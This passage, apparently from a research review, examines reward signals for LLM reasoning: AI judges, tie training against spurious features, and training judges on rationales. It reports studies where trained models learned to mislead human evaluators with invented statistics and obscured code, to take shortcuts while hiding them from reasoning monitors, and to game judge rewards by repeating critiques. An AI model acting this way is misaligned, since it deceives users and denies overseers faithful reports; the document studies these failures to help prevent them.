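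Their remedy also uses an AI judge and pairwise comparisons. When a model's solution reaches the right answer, the same model is given that answer and writes several more solutions. A small language model compares the original with each of these, and the original earns a bonus if it wins more than half the comparisons. The solutions written from the answer are usually poor, which makes the comparisons easy.

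*Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to open-ended requests. GPT-4o turns each pair of preferred and rejected responses into a checklist of what the preferred one took into account, and another language model scores new reasoning against the checklist. Because good reasoning and good responses tend to go together, the method subtracts the part of the checklist score that the response's own score would predict, and gives a bonus only for the remainder. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the full method's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 8 to 11 points against training without the checklist, and by 2 to 9 points against a version that skipped the subtraction. However, the checklists cover matters such as the user's constraints, and a chain of reasoning could address all of them with an invalid argument.

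AI judges scored the reasoning in all three projects, so none of the projects tests a policy trained on people's comparisons of whole chains. They also differ from DeepSeekMath-V2, whose proof generator was trained against a judge that had learned from experts' scores.

### Reasoning rewards that lowered accuracy

Lin and colleagues also tested three other ways of rewarding the reasoning, and all did worse on average than rewarding answers alone. The table shows average accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on tests related to its training and, for mathematics, on more general tests.

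| Reward for reasoning, in addition to the answer | Trained on mathematics | Trained on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 53.0% |
| A score for each chain on its own | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| Comparisons among the policy's own chains | 53.4% | 49.9% |
| Comparisons by a judge that has a reference solution | 52.5% | 52.4% |
| Comparisons with chains written from the answer | 55.5% | 55.4% |

The most likely explanation for the poor result in the second row is that small judges are bad at scoring a chain on its own. Of the three tested, two agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts only 53% and 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the third agreed 78% of the time. A reward from a judge near chance is mostly noise, and the policy may learn to produce whatever the judge happens to score highly.

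When the judges instead compared chains with ones written from the answer, their top choice out of eight was good 73% to 87% of the time. This measure isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures, but it suggests that the comparison format matters as well as the judge's ability. Even so, the best method beat rewarding answers alone by only 1.5 points in mathematics and 2.4 in medicine.

### More convincing mistakes

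In the experiments so far, the main risk was that the policy would satisfy an AI judge without reasoning better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined whether training could also make a policy better at misleading people. In the first of two tasks, a model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

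People then judged the output before and after training. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had 10 minutes and could run their own tests. They didn't know which model had produced the output.

| Task | Source of the training reward | Human errors, before → after | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before → after |
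|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Human judgments of single arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions | Human pairwise comparisons of chat responses | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | The two easiest tests for each program | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the share of outputs that were correct, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. After the model was trained on human judgments of single arguments, readers judging its outputs did worse than chance. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't trying less hard.

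The trained model's arguments were more consistent. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one choice and end by defending the other. Afterward, it usually stuck to its choice and supported it with invented statistics, selected quotations or subtle errors about causes. The model's programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious bugs that students looked for. One program passed every test a student wrote, but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first test.

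The reward for programs had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between two students. Yet training a policy against this reward made the students' verdicts less accurate. A judge's agreement with people before training therefore doesn't show that it will remain a good guide once a policy has trained against it.

Wen and colleagues repeated the training with an accurate reward, based on the correct answer for questions and the full set of tests for programs. Correctness improved, and the rise in wrong outputs that people accepted was much smaller. But the reward didn't depend on the model's explanations, and readers often found these so unconvincing that they marked themselves unsure.

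The question-answering results face a serious objection. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. It could therefore reward a plausible argument but could not check it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases, by GPT-4o's estimate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

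They then gave both models the full passage, replaced the policy with a newer model and had it reason before answering. With the reward based on pairwise comparisons, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but the decline in the original experiment also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

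Chandna and colleagues fixed only one of the three settings. Their result shows that the policy can learn to answer correctly when it has the necessary information. They didn't repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the policy's remaining wrong answers would be more persuasive than before. The programming result also stands for now, although they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

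Because of the flaw, the study is poor evidence of how often ordinary training misleads people, but it illustrates fairly well what happens when a judge can't observe the core feature, as with the simulated robot that spilled the food. Wen and colleagues told their critics that limited information was a realistic part of the design. That is debatable for questions about a short story, since a developer could give annotators the story. It is more plausible for a proof that is too long or technical for the annotator to check, where the policy may also do better by learning what looks right.

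### A shortcut under an accurate reward

Removing the judge's errors doesn't guarantee that a policy learns to reason. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained three small models on puzzles about the prices of dishes. Each puzzle gives relations between prices, and the model has to find one price, which takes 5 to 14 steps. In half the puzzles, they removed a necessary relation, so the right answer was "Unknown". The reward depended only on the final answer, and it was always accurate.

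After training with GRPO, all three models answered "Unknown" every time. They got every unanswerable puzzle right and every answerable one wrong, for an overall accuracy of exactly 50%. This happened partly because the starting models solved less than 1% of the answerable puzzles, so nearly every attempt at one earned the same low reward. GRPO compares solutions within a group, so a group with equal rewards provides no signal. Answering "Unknown" was sometimes right, so it was almost the only behavior training could reinforce.

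A judge of individual steps could have given credit for a partly correct derivation. The researchers instead added a complete correct solution to every group, so the policy always had one good example to learn from. Accuracy rose to 99.3% for the largest of the newer models, but only to 60.6% and 65.7% for the other two. Training the models on easier puzzles first worked very well for two of the three but not at all for the smallest.

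These figures measure final answers, so they don't show whether the steps became valid. But they support one interpretation of the grade-school experiment, where policies that had first imitated human solutions reasoned well under every reward. On this interpretation, a reward can only reinforce reasoning that the policy already produces at least occasionally.

### Why approved reasoning need not be faithful

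Even a perfect judge of validity can't reward faithfulness directly, because solution A earns the same score whether the policy worked out 13 from the written steps or recalled it from memory. Training may still favor faithful reasoning indirectly. A policy may be unable to solve a hard, unfamiliar problem without writing out intermediate results, so rewarding right answers encourages it to use them, but this incentive is absent when the policy has memorized the answer.

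Lin and colleagues looked for signs of this in the policies they had trained on memorized problems. They used the logit lens, which translates the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next word. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the final answer became much more probable in the early layers, and it stayed prominent there while the model wrote its chain. This suggests that the model had retrieved the answer before the written reasoning could have produced it. Proving that the answer was independent of the chain would still require tests that change or cut the text.

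A second measurement is harder to interpret. The researchers compared how improbable a solution was under the model with the reasoning first and with the answer first. On memorized problems, the advantage of putting the reasoning first fell from 14.84 in the original model to 6.08 after training on answers, and to 0.93 after reinforcement learning. They conclude that the answer now led to the reasoning in about half the cases. But an average near zero doesn't show how many cases go each way. The rules of probability also imply that any model with consistent estimates should give both orders the same probability, whichever way it reasons. The advantage also fell on problems the model hadn't memorized, from 13.72 to 4.28.

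Rewarding a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed shortcuts openly much less often but more often took them without mentioning them.

Suppose that solving a problem properly succeeds 60% of the time, earning 0.6 on average, while a shortcut always gets the right answer and earns 1. If the judge subtracts 0.5 for any shortcut that appears in the text, an openly described shortcut earns only 0.5, less than the proper method. But a policy that takes the shortcut and writes a conventional solution still earns 1. The proper method would earn the most only if the judge could also detect the hidden shortcut, or if the developer changed the problem so that the shortcut no longer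 worked. Xu explains earlier experiments similarly, arguing that after developers patched a reward that had allowed open cheating, the best available policy was to cheat and hide it.

Whether this matters depends on why someone reads the chain. A pupil learning to divide pencils among friends needs valid steps, and it doesn't matter if the model already had the answer. A developer checking whether the model cheated needs faithful reasoning, and rewarding how the chain looks can make it less useful for this check.

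## Changing the comparison data to weaken shortcuts

Training a policy amplifies its judge's biases, so a developer would want to correct the judge first. Adding a different kind of comparison can remove biases that would remain even with unlimited data of the original kind. The best-studied remedy is tie training, which adds pairs of equally good responses and picks the winner of each pair by coin toss. It greatly reduced reliance on spurious features in tasks where researchers could construct exact or nearly exact ties. Its value for reasoning is less certain, because someone has to know that two chains of reasoning are equally valid.

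### Why random labels teach a model something

Solution A to the pencil problem and a copy of A padded with harmless filler are equally valid but differ in length. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues propose adding such pairs to the training data, choosing the winner at random and leaving the loss unchanged. A developer could also include each pair twice, once with each version as the winner.

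If the judge scores the padded copy higher by 1, the loss is 0.31 when the coin flip picks the copy and 1.31 when it picks the original, an average of 0.81. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.69 either way, so training closes the gap between the scores. Since the two solutions are equally valid, it can do so only by reducing the weight on features that do differ, such as length.

In the earlier two-feature example, annotators slightly favored longer solutions, and training settled on weights of 0.62 for validity and 0.22 for length. Adding ties changes a single number in the equations:

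$$\theta_c + 0.8\,\theta_s = 0.80, \qquad 0.8\,\theta_c + (1 + k)\,\theta_s = 0.72$$

Here *k* is the number of ties per ordinary comparison, multiplied by the variance of the length difference within ties. Solving the equations gives a weight on length of 0.08/(0.36 + *k*). If ties make up 30% of the data and their variance is 1, *k* is 0.43 and the weights become 0.72 and 0.10.

The table also includes the example in which validity and length had a correlation of 0.95. In that example, the same small lean in the labels shifted nearly all the weight to length. Each cell gives the weight on validity, then the weight on length.

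| Share of ties | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62, 0.22 | 0.02, 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.66, 0.17 | 0.44, 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.72, 0.10 | 0.66, 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.75, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.07 |

Ties help most when two features nearly always occur together. The weight on validity rises toward 0.80 as the weight on length stops absorbing part of validity's effect. Moya and colleagues observed the same thing in linear models, where adding ties moved the core weights about four fifths of the way to the values they would have had without any spurious features. The data must still include some ordinary comparisons, because a model can't learn from ties alone that valid solutions are better than invalid ones.

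### What the theorem guarantees

Moya and colleagues prove that ties shrink the combined contribution of the spurious features to the model's scores. The proof covers log-linear policies with small score differences, and it assumes that adding ties doesn't indirectly strengthen the push toward spurious features through their correlation with core ones. If a share α of the data are ordinary comparisons, the spurious features have variance λ₀ in those comparisons and σ² in the ties, and each feature varies independently of the other spurious ones, the overall size of the spurious weights shrinks at least by the factor

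$$\frac{\alpha\lambda_0}{\alpha\lambda_0 + (1-\alpha)\sigma^2}$$

With 30% ties and equal variances, this factor is 0.70. The two-feature example shows a larger reduction, from 0.22 to 0.10. The factor also falls when differences within ties are larger, to 0.32 with five times the variance. The reductions in the linear experiments closely followed the formula.

The guarantee covers the spurious features together, so the weight on one of them can still rise. Suppose length and a confident tone have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and are uncorrelated with validity, and a model starts with a weight of 0.20 on length and 0 on tone. If ties that differ only in length make up 30% of the data, both weights settle at about 0.09. The model relies less on the two features overall, but it now rewards a confident tone because tone helps predict which solution is longer. Developers should therefore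 vary many features within ties. This can also reduce the weight on features that nobody has identified, as long as the tied responses differ in them.

### What ties did in experiments

The neural network described earlier stayed at about 25% accuracy under reversed correlations however much data it received. When ties made up a quarter of its data, its accuracy rose to about 70%. Ties made little visible difference with small training sets, where the network still had much to learn about the task itself. The spurious gap, which is the difference in accuracy between pairs where the spurious features help and pairs where they mislead, fell from about 70 points to 45.

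These two results don't fit together well. In nearly all the reversed pairs, the spurious features favor the worse item, so 70% accuracy on those pairs should leave a gap of at most about 30 points. Both measures improved, but by how much is uncertain.

In the hotel experiment described earlier, Moya and colleagues also trained their small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the 5,000 ordinary comparisons plus ties, which are pairs of hotels with nearly equal true quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the best values for irrelevant attributes such as building age and lobby size, and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, those attributes followed the small remaining difference in quality. The table shows how often the model chose the better hotel.

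| Training data | Correlations kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With 30% non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie add the same amount of data, so extra data can't explain the 10-point advantage of informative ties when the correlations were reversed. The advantage was only 1 point when the correlations were removed instead.

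Another odd result is that the model with informative ties did better with the correlations reversed than with them removed. A model that still relied a little on lobby size should do worst when better hotels have smaller lobbies. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues warn that accuracy under reversal can also rise because a model has learned to prefer small lobbies. To check for this, they use accuracy with the correlations removed, where a shortcut in either direction only adds noise. By that measure, informative ties improved the model by 9 points instead of 23.

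A modest number of ties may be enough. In a separate set of runs, raising the share of ties from zero to half increased accuracy under reversal by 22 points, and 11 of those points came from the first 10% of ties.

### Choosing the most useful ties

If the judge already gives solution A and its padded copy equal scores, training on the pair as a tie changes nothing. The strength of a tie's push is proportional to tanh(*m*/2), where *m* is the score gap, so a tie with a gap of 1.2 pushes about 11 times as hard as one with a gap of 0.1.

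A tie's effect also depends on which features differ between its two responses. Moya and colleagues derive a formula for how much each tie would reduce spurious reliance, and some ties increase it. Using the formula on a neural network requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. It takes less computation to train a judge on ordinary comparisons, score both responses in each candidate tie and keep the ties with the largest score gaps. The two methods performed about equally well in most experiments. In a linear model, 100 ties chosen by score gap improved accuracy under reversal as much as about 300 chosen at random.

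The researchers then tested the rule on two language tasks, using 5,000 ordinary comparisons and 2,000 candidate ties for each. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie paired a hotel's profile with a copy whose irrelevant attributes had been changed, so the two were exactly equal in quality. In the other task, the model had to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, and the safe responses usually contained more emojis. Each tie in this task paired a safe response with a copy that had no emojis.

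| Test | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, correlations reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels, correlations removed | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Emojis, correlation removed | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |

In the hotel task, models trained on the largest-gap ties or on all 2,000 ties were about as accurate with the correlations reversed as with them removed. This is better evidence than the first hotel experiment gave that ties weakened the shortcut instead of reversing it. The model trained on random ties was still 11 points less accurate with the correlations reversed than with them removed, so it kept part of the shortcut. With the emoji correlation reversed, choosing 500 ties by score gap gave 68.4% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for random ties. Using all the ties slightly lowered accuracy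 on ordinary emoji data, from 96.1% to 92.6%. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, relied even more on the irrelevant hotel attributes and was right only 12.7% of the time under reversal. Its accuracy rose to 27.2% with 500 random ties and 62.6% with the 500 largest-gap ties, though that experiment ran only once.

These models trained on the ordinary comparisons and the ties together from the start. Adding ties after a model had finished training on the comparisons worked less well. With all 2,000 ties added afterward, the hotel model reached 80.2% accuracy under reversal, compared with 95.3% when trained on both from the start. Its average squared score gap on held-out ties rose from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas training on both from the start reduced it to 0.5. A developer who added ties to an existing judge and checked only accuracy could wrongly conclude that the judge had stopped using the spurious features.

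Choosing ties by score gap is risky when the tie labels may be wrong. Suppose annotators mark two proofs as equally valid because they missed an error in one of them. A judge that detected the error would give the pair a large score gap, the rule would select the pair, and training would teach the judge to ignore the error. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because their tied pairs differed only in features known to be irrelevant.

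### Pairs that oppose a named shortcut

A developer could instead add pairs in which the more valid solution is shorter. Moya and colleagues did not compare such pairs with ties, but the two-feature example shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose 30% of the data are pairs in which one solution scores 1 higher on validity and 1 lower on length, and annotators choose between them by validity with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. The weights become 0.78 on validity and 0.06 on length, slightly better than the 0.72 and 0.10 with ties.

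If the developer instead always labels the more valid solution the winner, about 4% of such pairs are enough to bring the weight on length to zero. With 30%, the weight falls to −0.43, so the judge penalizes long solutions even when they are valid. Ties can't overshoot this way, because the average loss on them is lowest when the two scores are equal. Opposed pairs also require the developer to name and measure the shortcut, while ties can weaken several unnamed shortcuts at once.

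### Inverted labels for differences in style

Some apparent preferences are ties with biased labels. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, found many of these when teaching language models new facts. They trained a model on text about a set of documents, then used DPO to help it answer questions about them. In each pair, the preferred response was a reference answer and the rejected response was the model's own answer. But on one dataset, about two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, such as length and wording. Standard DPO made these correct answers less likely along with the wrong ones.

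Their remedy uses another language model to judge whether each rejected answer is correct. If it is, they swap the labels so that the rejected answer, which the model wrote itself, becomes the preferred one. They then weight the swapped pairs so that the pushes toward and away from the reference style cancel. For example, if two of five rejected answers are wrong and three are right, each of the three swapped pairs gets a weight of 2/3. The two ordinary pairs push toward the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the three swapped pairs push away from it equally strongly.

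On multiple-choice questions about long stories, the method raised accuracy from 56.2% before DPO to 59.2%. Standard DPO reached 56.5% at best and lowered accuracy to 52.8% with its original settings. These figures use each method's best checkpoint, and the improvement varied in size across three seeds but was always positive. On questions about facts that had changed over time, the method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98.2%, while standard DPO lowered it to 73.8%. These results come from one seed, and the same language model judged the training pairs and scored the answers.

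In the two-feature model, inverted labels remove winners' average lead in style over losers, while ties penalize any score gap that style produces. The inverted labels fully cancel the push on style only at the first training step, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. An equal difference is plausible when every preferred answer follows one template, but less so for two reasoning chains from the same policy. Training for too long also caused problems in the story experiment, where 14% of the answers at the end repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

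### Reweighting pairs and penalizing score gaps

Counterfactual reweighting keeps the existing comparisons but changes how much each one counts. The developer uses edits like those used to test a judge to estimate how much each pair's result depends on one feature, then gives less weight to pairs whose result depends heavily on it. One version gives more weight to the rare pairs in which length and validity favor different solutions, until the two features are uncorrelated.

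Whether this version works depends on why the judge relies on length. In the earlier example, where annotators ignored length but the model could read validity only with as much noise as signal, the model's weights were 0.21 on its reading of validity and 0.47 on length. After reweighting, length no longer helps the model guess what it can't read, and the weights become 0.40 and 0. But if the annotators themselves give credit for length, changing how much each pair counts doesn't remove that credit from their choices, and reweighting would leave the weights at 0.62 and 0.22. Ties can reduce a bias in the labels because a coin flip picks the winner instead of an annotator. Weighting pairs according to which response won can also correct biased labels, but the developer has to decide how large the correction should be.

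An invariance penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the score gap between a response and an altered copy of equal quality. For small gaps this is nearly the same as tie training, because the average loss on a tie with a gap of *m* is approximately

$$\ln 2 + \frac{m^2}{8}$$

A squared penalty pushes harder as the gap grows, while the push from a tie levels off. A pair that isn't really equal therefore does more damage under the penalty. The penalty also changes the training objective and requires the developer to choose its strength. Moya and colleagues leave a comparison between ties and this kind of regularization to future work.

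Correcting the objective for a single feature, such as length, can be simpler. Yamamoto and Kawahara also tested SamPO, a variant of DPO that counts the same number of tokens (word fragments) from each response, which removes the direct effect of length. SamPO raised accuracy on the story questions from 56.2% to 57.3%, about a third of the gain from inverting labels, which suggests length was only part of the problem.

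| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties | Which responses are equally good | Finding or building the pairs, then retraining | Hotel accuracy with correlations removed rose from 74% to 83% in one experiment and from 73% to 96% in another |
| Opposed pairs | The shortcut, and which response is better | Building the pairs and finding the right number of them | Weight on length fell from 0.22 to 0.06 in the worked example, or to −0.43 with labels that were always correct |
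| Inverted style labels | Which rejected responses are actually correct | A model's judgment on every pair | Accuracy on story questions rose from 56.2% to 59.2% |
| Counterfactual reweighting | The shortcut, and how each pair depends on it | Rewriting or rescoring every pair | Removed the weight on length in one worked example but had no effect when the labels themselves were biased |
| Invariance penalty | Which changes leave quality the same | Altered copies, a new loss term and a choice of strength | Nearly the same effect as ties for small score gaps |

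A developer could also ask annotators to name the feature that decided their choice, which provides some of the missing information directly.

### Ties between reasoning chains

A tie between reasoning chains could be two valid proofs of the same theorem, one 10 lines long and the other 30. Exact ties are easier to define for validity than for overall quality, because no chain can be more valid than one in which every step follows. A program can confirm that every step of a formal proof follows. In the pencil problem, solution A and the single line "(4 × 12 − 9) ÷ 3 = 13" would form a tie that weakens a preference for length.

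Pairs of invalid chains could also be useful. Solutions B and C are both invalid, but only C reaches the right answer. If the developer treats validity as all or nothing, labeling this pair at random would reduce the credit a judge gives for right answers. This is appropriate only for a judge meant to score validity alone.

The hotel experiments didn't test ties of this kind. A hotel's price, distance and rating appear in its description, so the model could read the core features about as easily as the irrelevant ones. Validity is harder to detect, and ties alone don't make it easier. In the example with the noisy reading of validity, making 30% of the data ties between solutions and their padded copies raises the weight on the reading from 0.21 to 0.28 and lowers the weight on length from 0.47 to 0.29. Even with a very large share of ties, the weight on the reading would reach only 0.40,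 half of the annotators' true weight of 0.80. The judge would then stop rewarding length but would still misjudge many steps.

Short proofs also often leave steps for the reader to fill in. The grading experiments with missing steps showed that people disagree about whether this is a flaw. If a developer labels a short proof that omits steps as tied with a long one that includes them, the label teaches the judge to tolerate omissions, even if the developer didn't intend that.

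### Whether finding ties requires the missing judgment

One reader objected that the tie-training proposal seems to assume the developer can identify real ties, an ability the developer lacks, since people can mistake two responses that only look equally good for a tie.

In the two-feature example, annotators whose choices follow weights of 0.62 for validity and 0.22 for length would consider two solutions equal if one were longer by 1 and less valid by 0.36. A judge trained on their comparisons already gives those two solutions the same score, so the developer could add any number of ties from these annotators without changing the judge.

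The researchers who proposed tie training accept that it can't take a model beyond the most careful judge available, but they argue that it can still weaken features that mislead only quick judges. Suppose annotators who skim tend to choose the more confident of two proofs. If other annotators check every line of some proofs and identify pairs that are equally valid, training on those pairs will reduce the weight the model gives to confidence. Only the ties then need the expensive checking, rather than every comparison. But if the careful annotators also miss a subtle error, they will call the pair a tie, and training will push the model to overlook the error.

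Random mistakes in choosing ties matter less if they are small. Moya and colleagues found that near-ties still worked well in linear models, but the core features in those pairs had only one fiftieth of the variance of the spurious features. In the two-feature example, suppose the pairs chosen as ties vary half as much in validity as ordinary pairs do, and these differences are unrelated to length. The weights then become 0.52 on validity and 0.21 on length, so the judge relies on length almost as much as before and relies less on validity.

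Annotators who can check two solutions this closely could instead say which one is slightly better. Proponents of tie training argue that this would be riskier, because spurious features are most likely to sway such close decisions. Labels assigned by coin toss, by contrast, do not favor the longer solution.

Another method, RRM, avoids judging quality by pairing two responses written for other prompts and labeling them a tie for the current one. For example, solutions to two different problems about trains would be equally useless as answers to the pencil problem. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues explain that their theory doesn't cover these pairs, because the two responses generally differ in core features as well. If the pairs varied in the same way as ordinary ones, making them 30% of the data would reduce both weights by 30%, to 0.44 and 0.16. The judge's scores would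 be closer together, but it would rank every pair of solutions as before.

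## Training judges on the reasons for their verdicts

One judge may prefer solution A to solution B because B skips the subtraction, and another because A is longer. Training on verdicts alone rewards both judges equally. If annotators also say why they preferred A, a developer can reward a judge for giving similar reasons. Rewarding similar reasons has made judges more accurate in several experiments, and it has greatly changed what they write. It is less certain that the written reasons determine their verdicts.

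### Why right verdicts often come with bad reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models reach the right result through bad reasoning. This was very rare on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but common when models compared two responses from HelpSteer3, the dataset in which annotators justified their choices in a sentence or two. The critique behind a right verdict was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small model trained as a judge.

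They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose a judge can tell which response is better in 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right 80% of the time, and a quarter of its right verdicts will be lucky guesses. If a model could solve 60% of mathematics problems and guessed among 100 equally plausible answers on the rest, fewer than 1% of its right answers would be lucky. Rewarding a judge for right verdicts therefore reinforces many bad critiques.

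The two measurements are not quite comparable, though. For mathematics, a language model checked each solution against a reference solution. For the comparisons, it checked whether the critique resembled human annotators' critiques, so a sound critique that made a different point would count as flawed. Bad reasoning also may not stay rare on harder problems. Yeadon and colleagues found an error in the reasoning behind about one in six right answers to very hard physics questions.

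### Matching a judge's reasons to human ones

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, introduces a finer measure. The researchers had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments in HelpSteer3 into single points, keep only specific criticisms, merge duplicates and discard statements that conflicted with each other. This produced 1,000 comparisons, each with three to seven human reasons.

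The judge being tested lists five reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. A second language model compares the judge's list with the human list and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. Each reason can belong to only one match, so a vague remark such as "B has several errors" can't get credit for four separate criticisms. Rationale consistency is the average share of the human reasons that the judge recovers:

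$$\mathrm{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here *H*ₖ is the list of human reasons for comparison *k*, *s*ᵢⱼ is the score for matching human reason *i* with the judge's reason *j*, and π is a one-to-one matching. If a judge fully matches two of four human reasons and half-matches a third, its score on that comparison is 2.5/4, or 0.63.

One comparison involved advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Annotators preferred response B. They noted that A never named the game, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, but o3 identified three of these four points and o3-mini identified none. O3-mini praised B's emojis and the heading that described the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking whether they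 were.

The same difference appeared across the whole test, where the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models scored only about 0.4 on this measure. It is hard to say how low that is without knowing how many of one annotator's reasons another would give. A judge also gets no credit for a valid reason that nobody wrote down, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of its reasons were wrong.

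Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict reached for the wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". The term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to conceal different goals. Their experiments provide no evidence of such concealment, since a judge that praises emojis may simply have learned a shortcut.

### A reward for reasons and verdicts together

To train a judge on reasons, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two rewards. The first is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The second is average precision, a measure from research on search engines that depends on which of the judge's reasons match and how early they appear:

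$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times \mathrm{AP}, \qquad \mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k} P_k\, I_k$$

*I*ₖ is 1 if the judge's *k*th reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise. *P*ₖ is the share of the first *k* reasons that match.

Suppose annotators gave four reasons for preferring solution A to solution B. The judge writes that B ignores the 9 pencils Maya gave away, that A is longer, and that B's answer is wrong. Only the first and third match reasons the annotators gave. The share of matches so far is 1 at the first reason and 2/3 at the third, and dividing the sum by the number of human reasons gives an average precision of (1 + 2/3)/4, or 0.42. The judge receives this as its reward if it chooses A, and 0 if it chooses B. Moving the remark about length to the end would raise average precision to 0.50, and only a list that began with matches for all four human reasons would score 1.

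Because the reward is a product, a right verdict with no matching reasons gets zero reward, just like a wrong verdict. Both factors were necessary. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them.

They compared this reward with one for verdicts alone, using the same data and training method (GRPO). The table shows rationale consistency on held-out HelpSteer3 comparisons and on a separate set of creative-writing comparisons judged by different annotators.

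| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Rewarded for verdicts | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Rewarded for verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made a judge's reasons worse, although its verdicts improved about as much as those of the judge also rewarded for its reasons. With verdict-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. It fell to almost zero when the reward included reasons. On HelpSteer3, the rise from 25% to 37% partly reflects training on what was being measured. On creative writing, the gain over the original judge was only 1.4 points, so rewarding reasons mostly prevented a decline.

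Accuracy on two benchmarks that the judges were not trained on is better evidence of general improvement. RM-Bench tests whether judges notice subtle errors and avoid being swayed by differences in style, and JudgeBench uses difficult questions about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Benchmark | 14B judge, verdicts only | 14B judge, with reasons | 30B judge, verdicts only | 30B judge, with reasons |
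|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 87.1% |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 92.6% | 95.7% | 95.9% | 95.5% |
| JudgeBench, overall | 70.0% | 79.1% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.6% | 91.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

The judge with 30 billion parameters improved by 2.2 and 6.3 points overall, with its largest gain in code and none in mathematics. These benchmarks score only the verdict, so they can't show whether the judge checked the steps.

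### Extra reasons and repeated ones

Average precision never falls when a judge adds reasons to the end of its list. In the pencil example, it would still be 0.42 if the judge added seven irrelevant criticisms, and it would rise if any of them happened to match. Wang, Liu and colleagues limited judges to five reasons during testing but not during training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues had this problem when they used a reward based on recall, the share of human reasons that a judge recovers. Their judge learned to write far too many critiques, and its accuracy on benchmarks fell. They switched to F1, which also accounts for the share of the judge's own reasons that match. In the pencil example, a list of three reasons with two matches has an F1 of 0.57. Adding seven irrelevant reasons would lower it to 0.29.

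Their reward is 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and slightly more than 1 for a right verdict whose main criticisms have an F1 above 0.5. A right verdict therefore always gets a higher reward than a wrong one, even if none of its criticisms match. During long training runs, judges still exploited the reward by repeating the same critique. The researchers then instructed the language model that did the matching to check for repetition.

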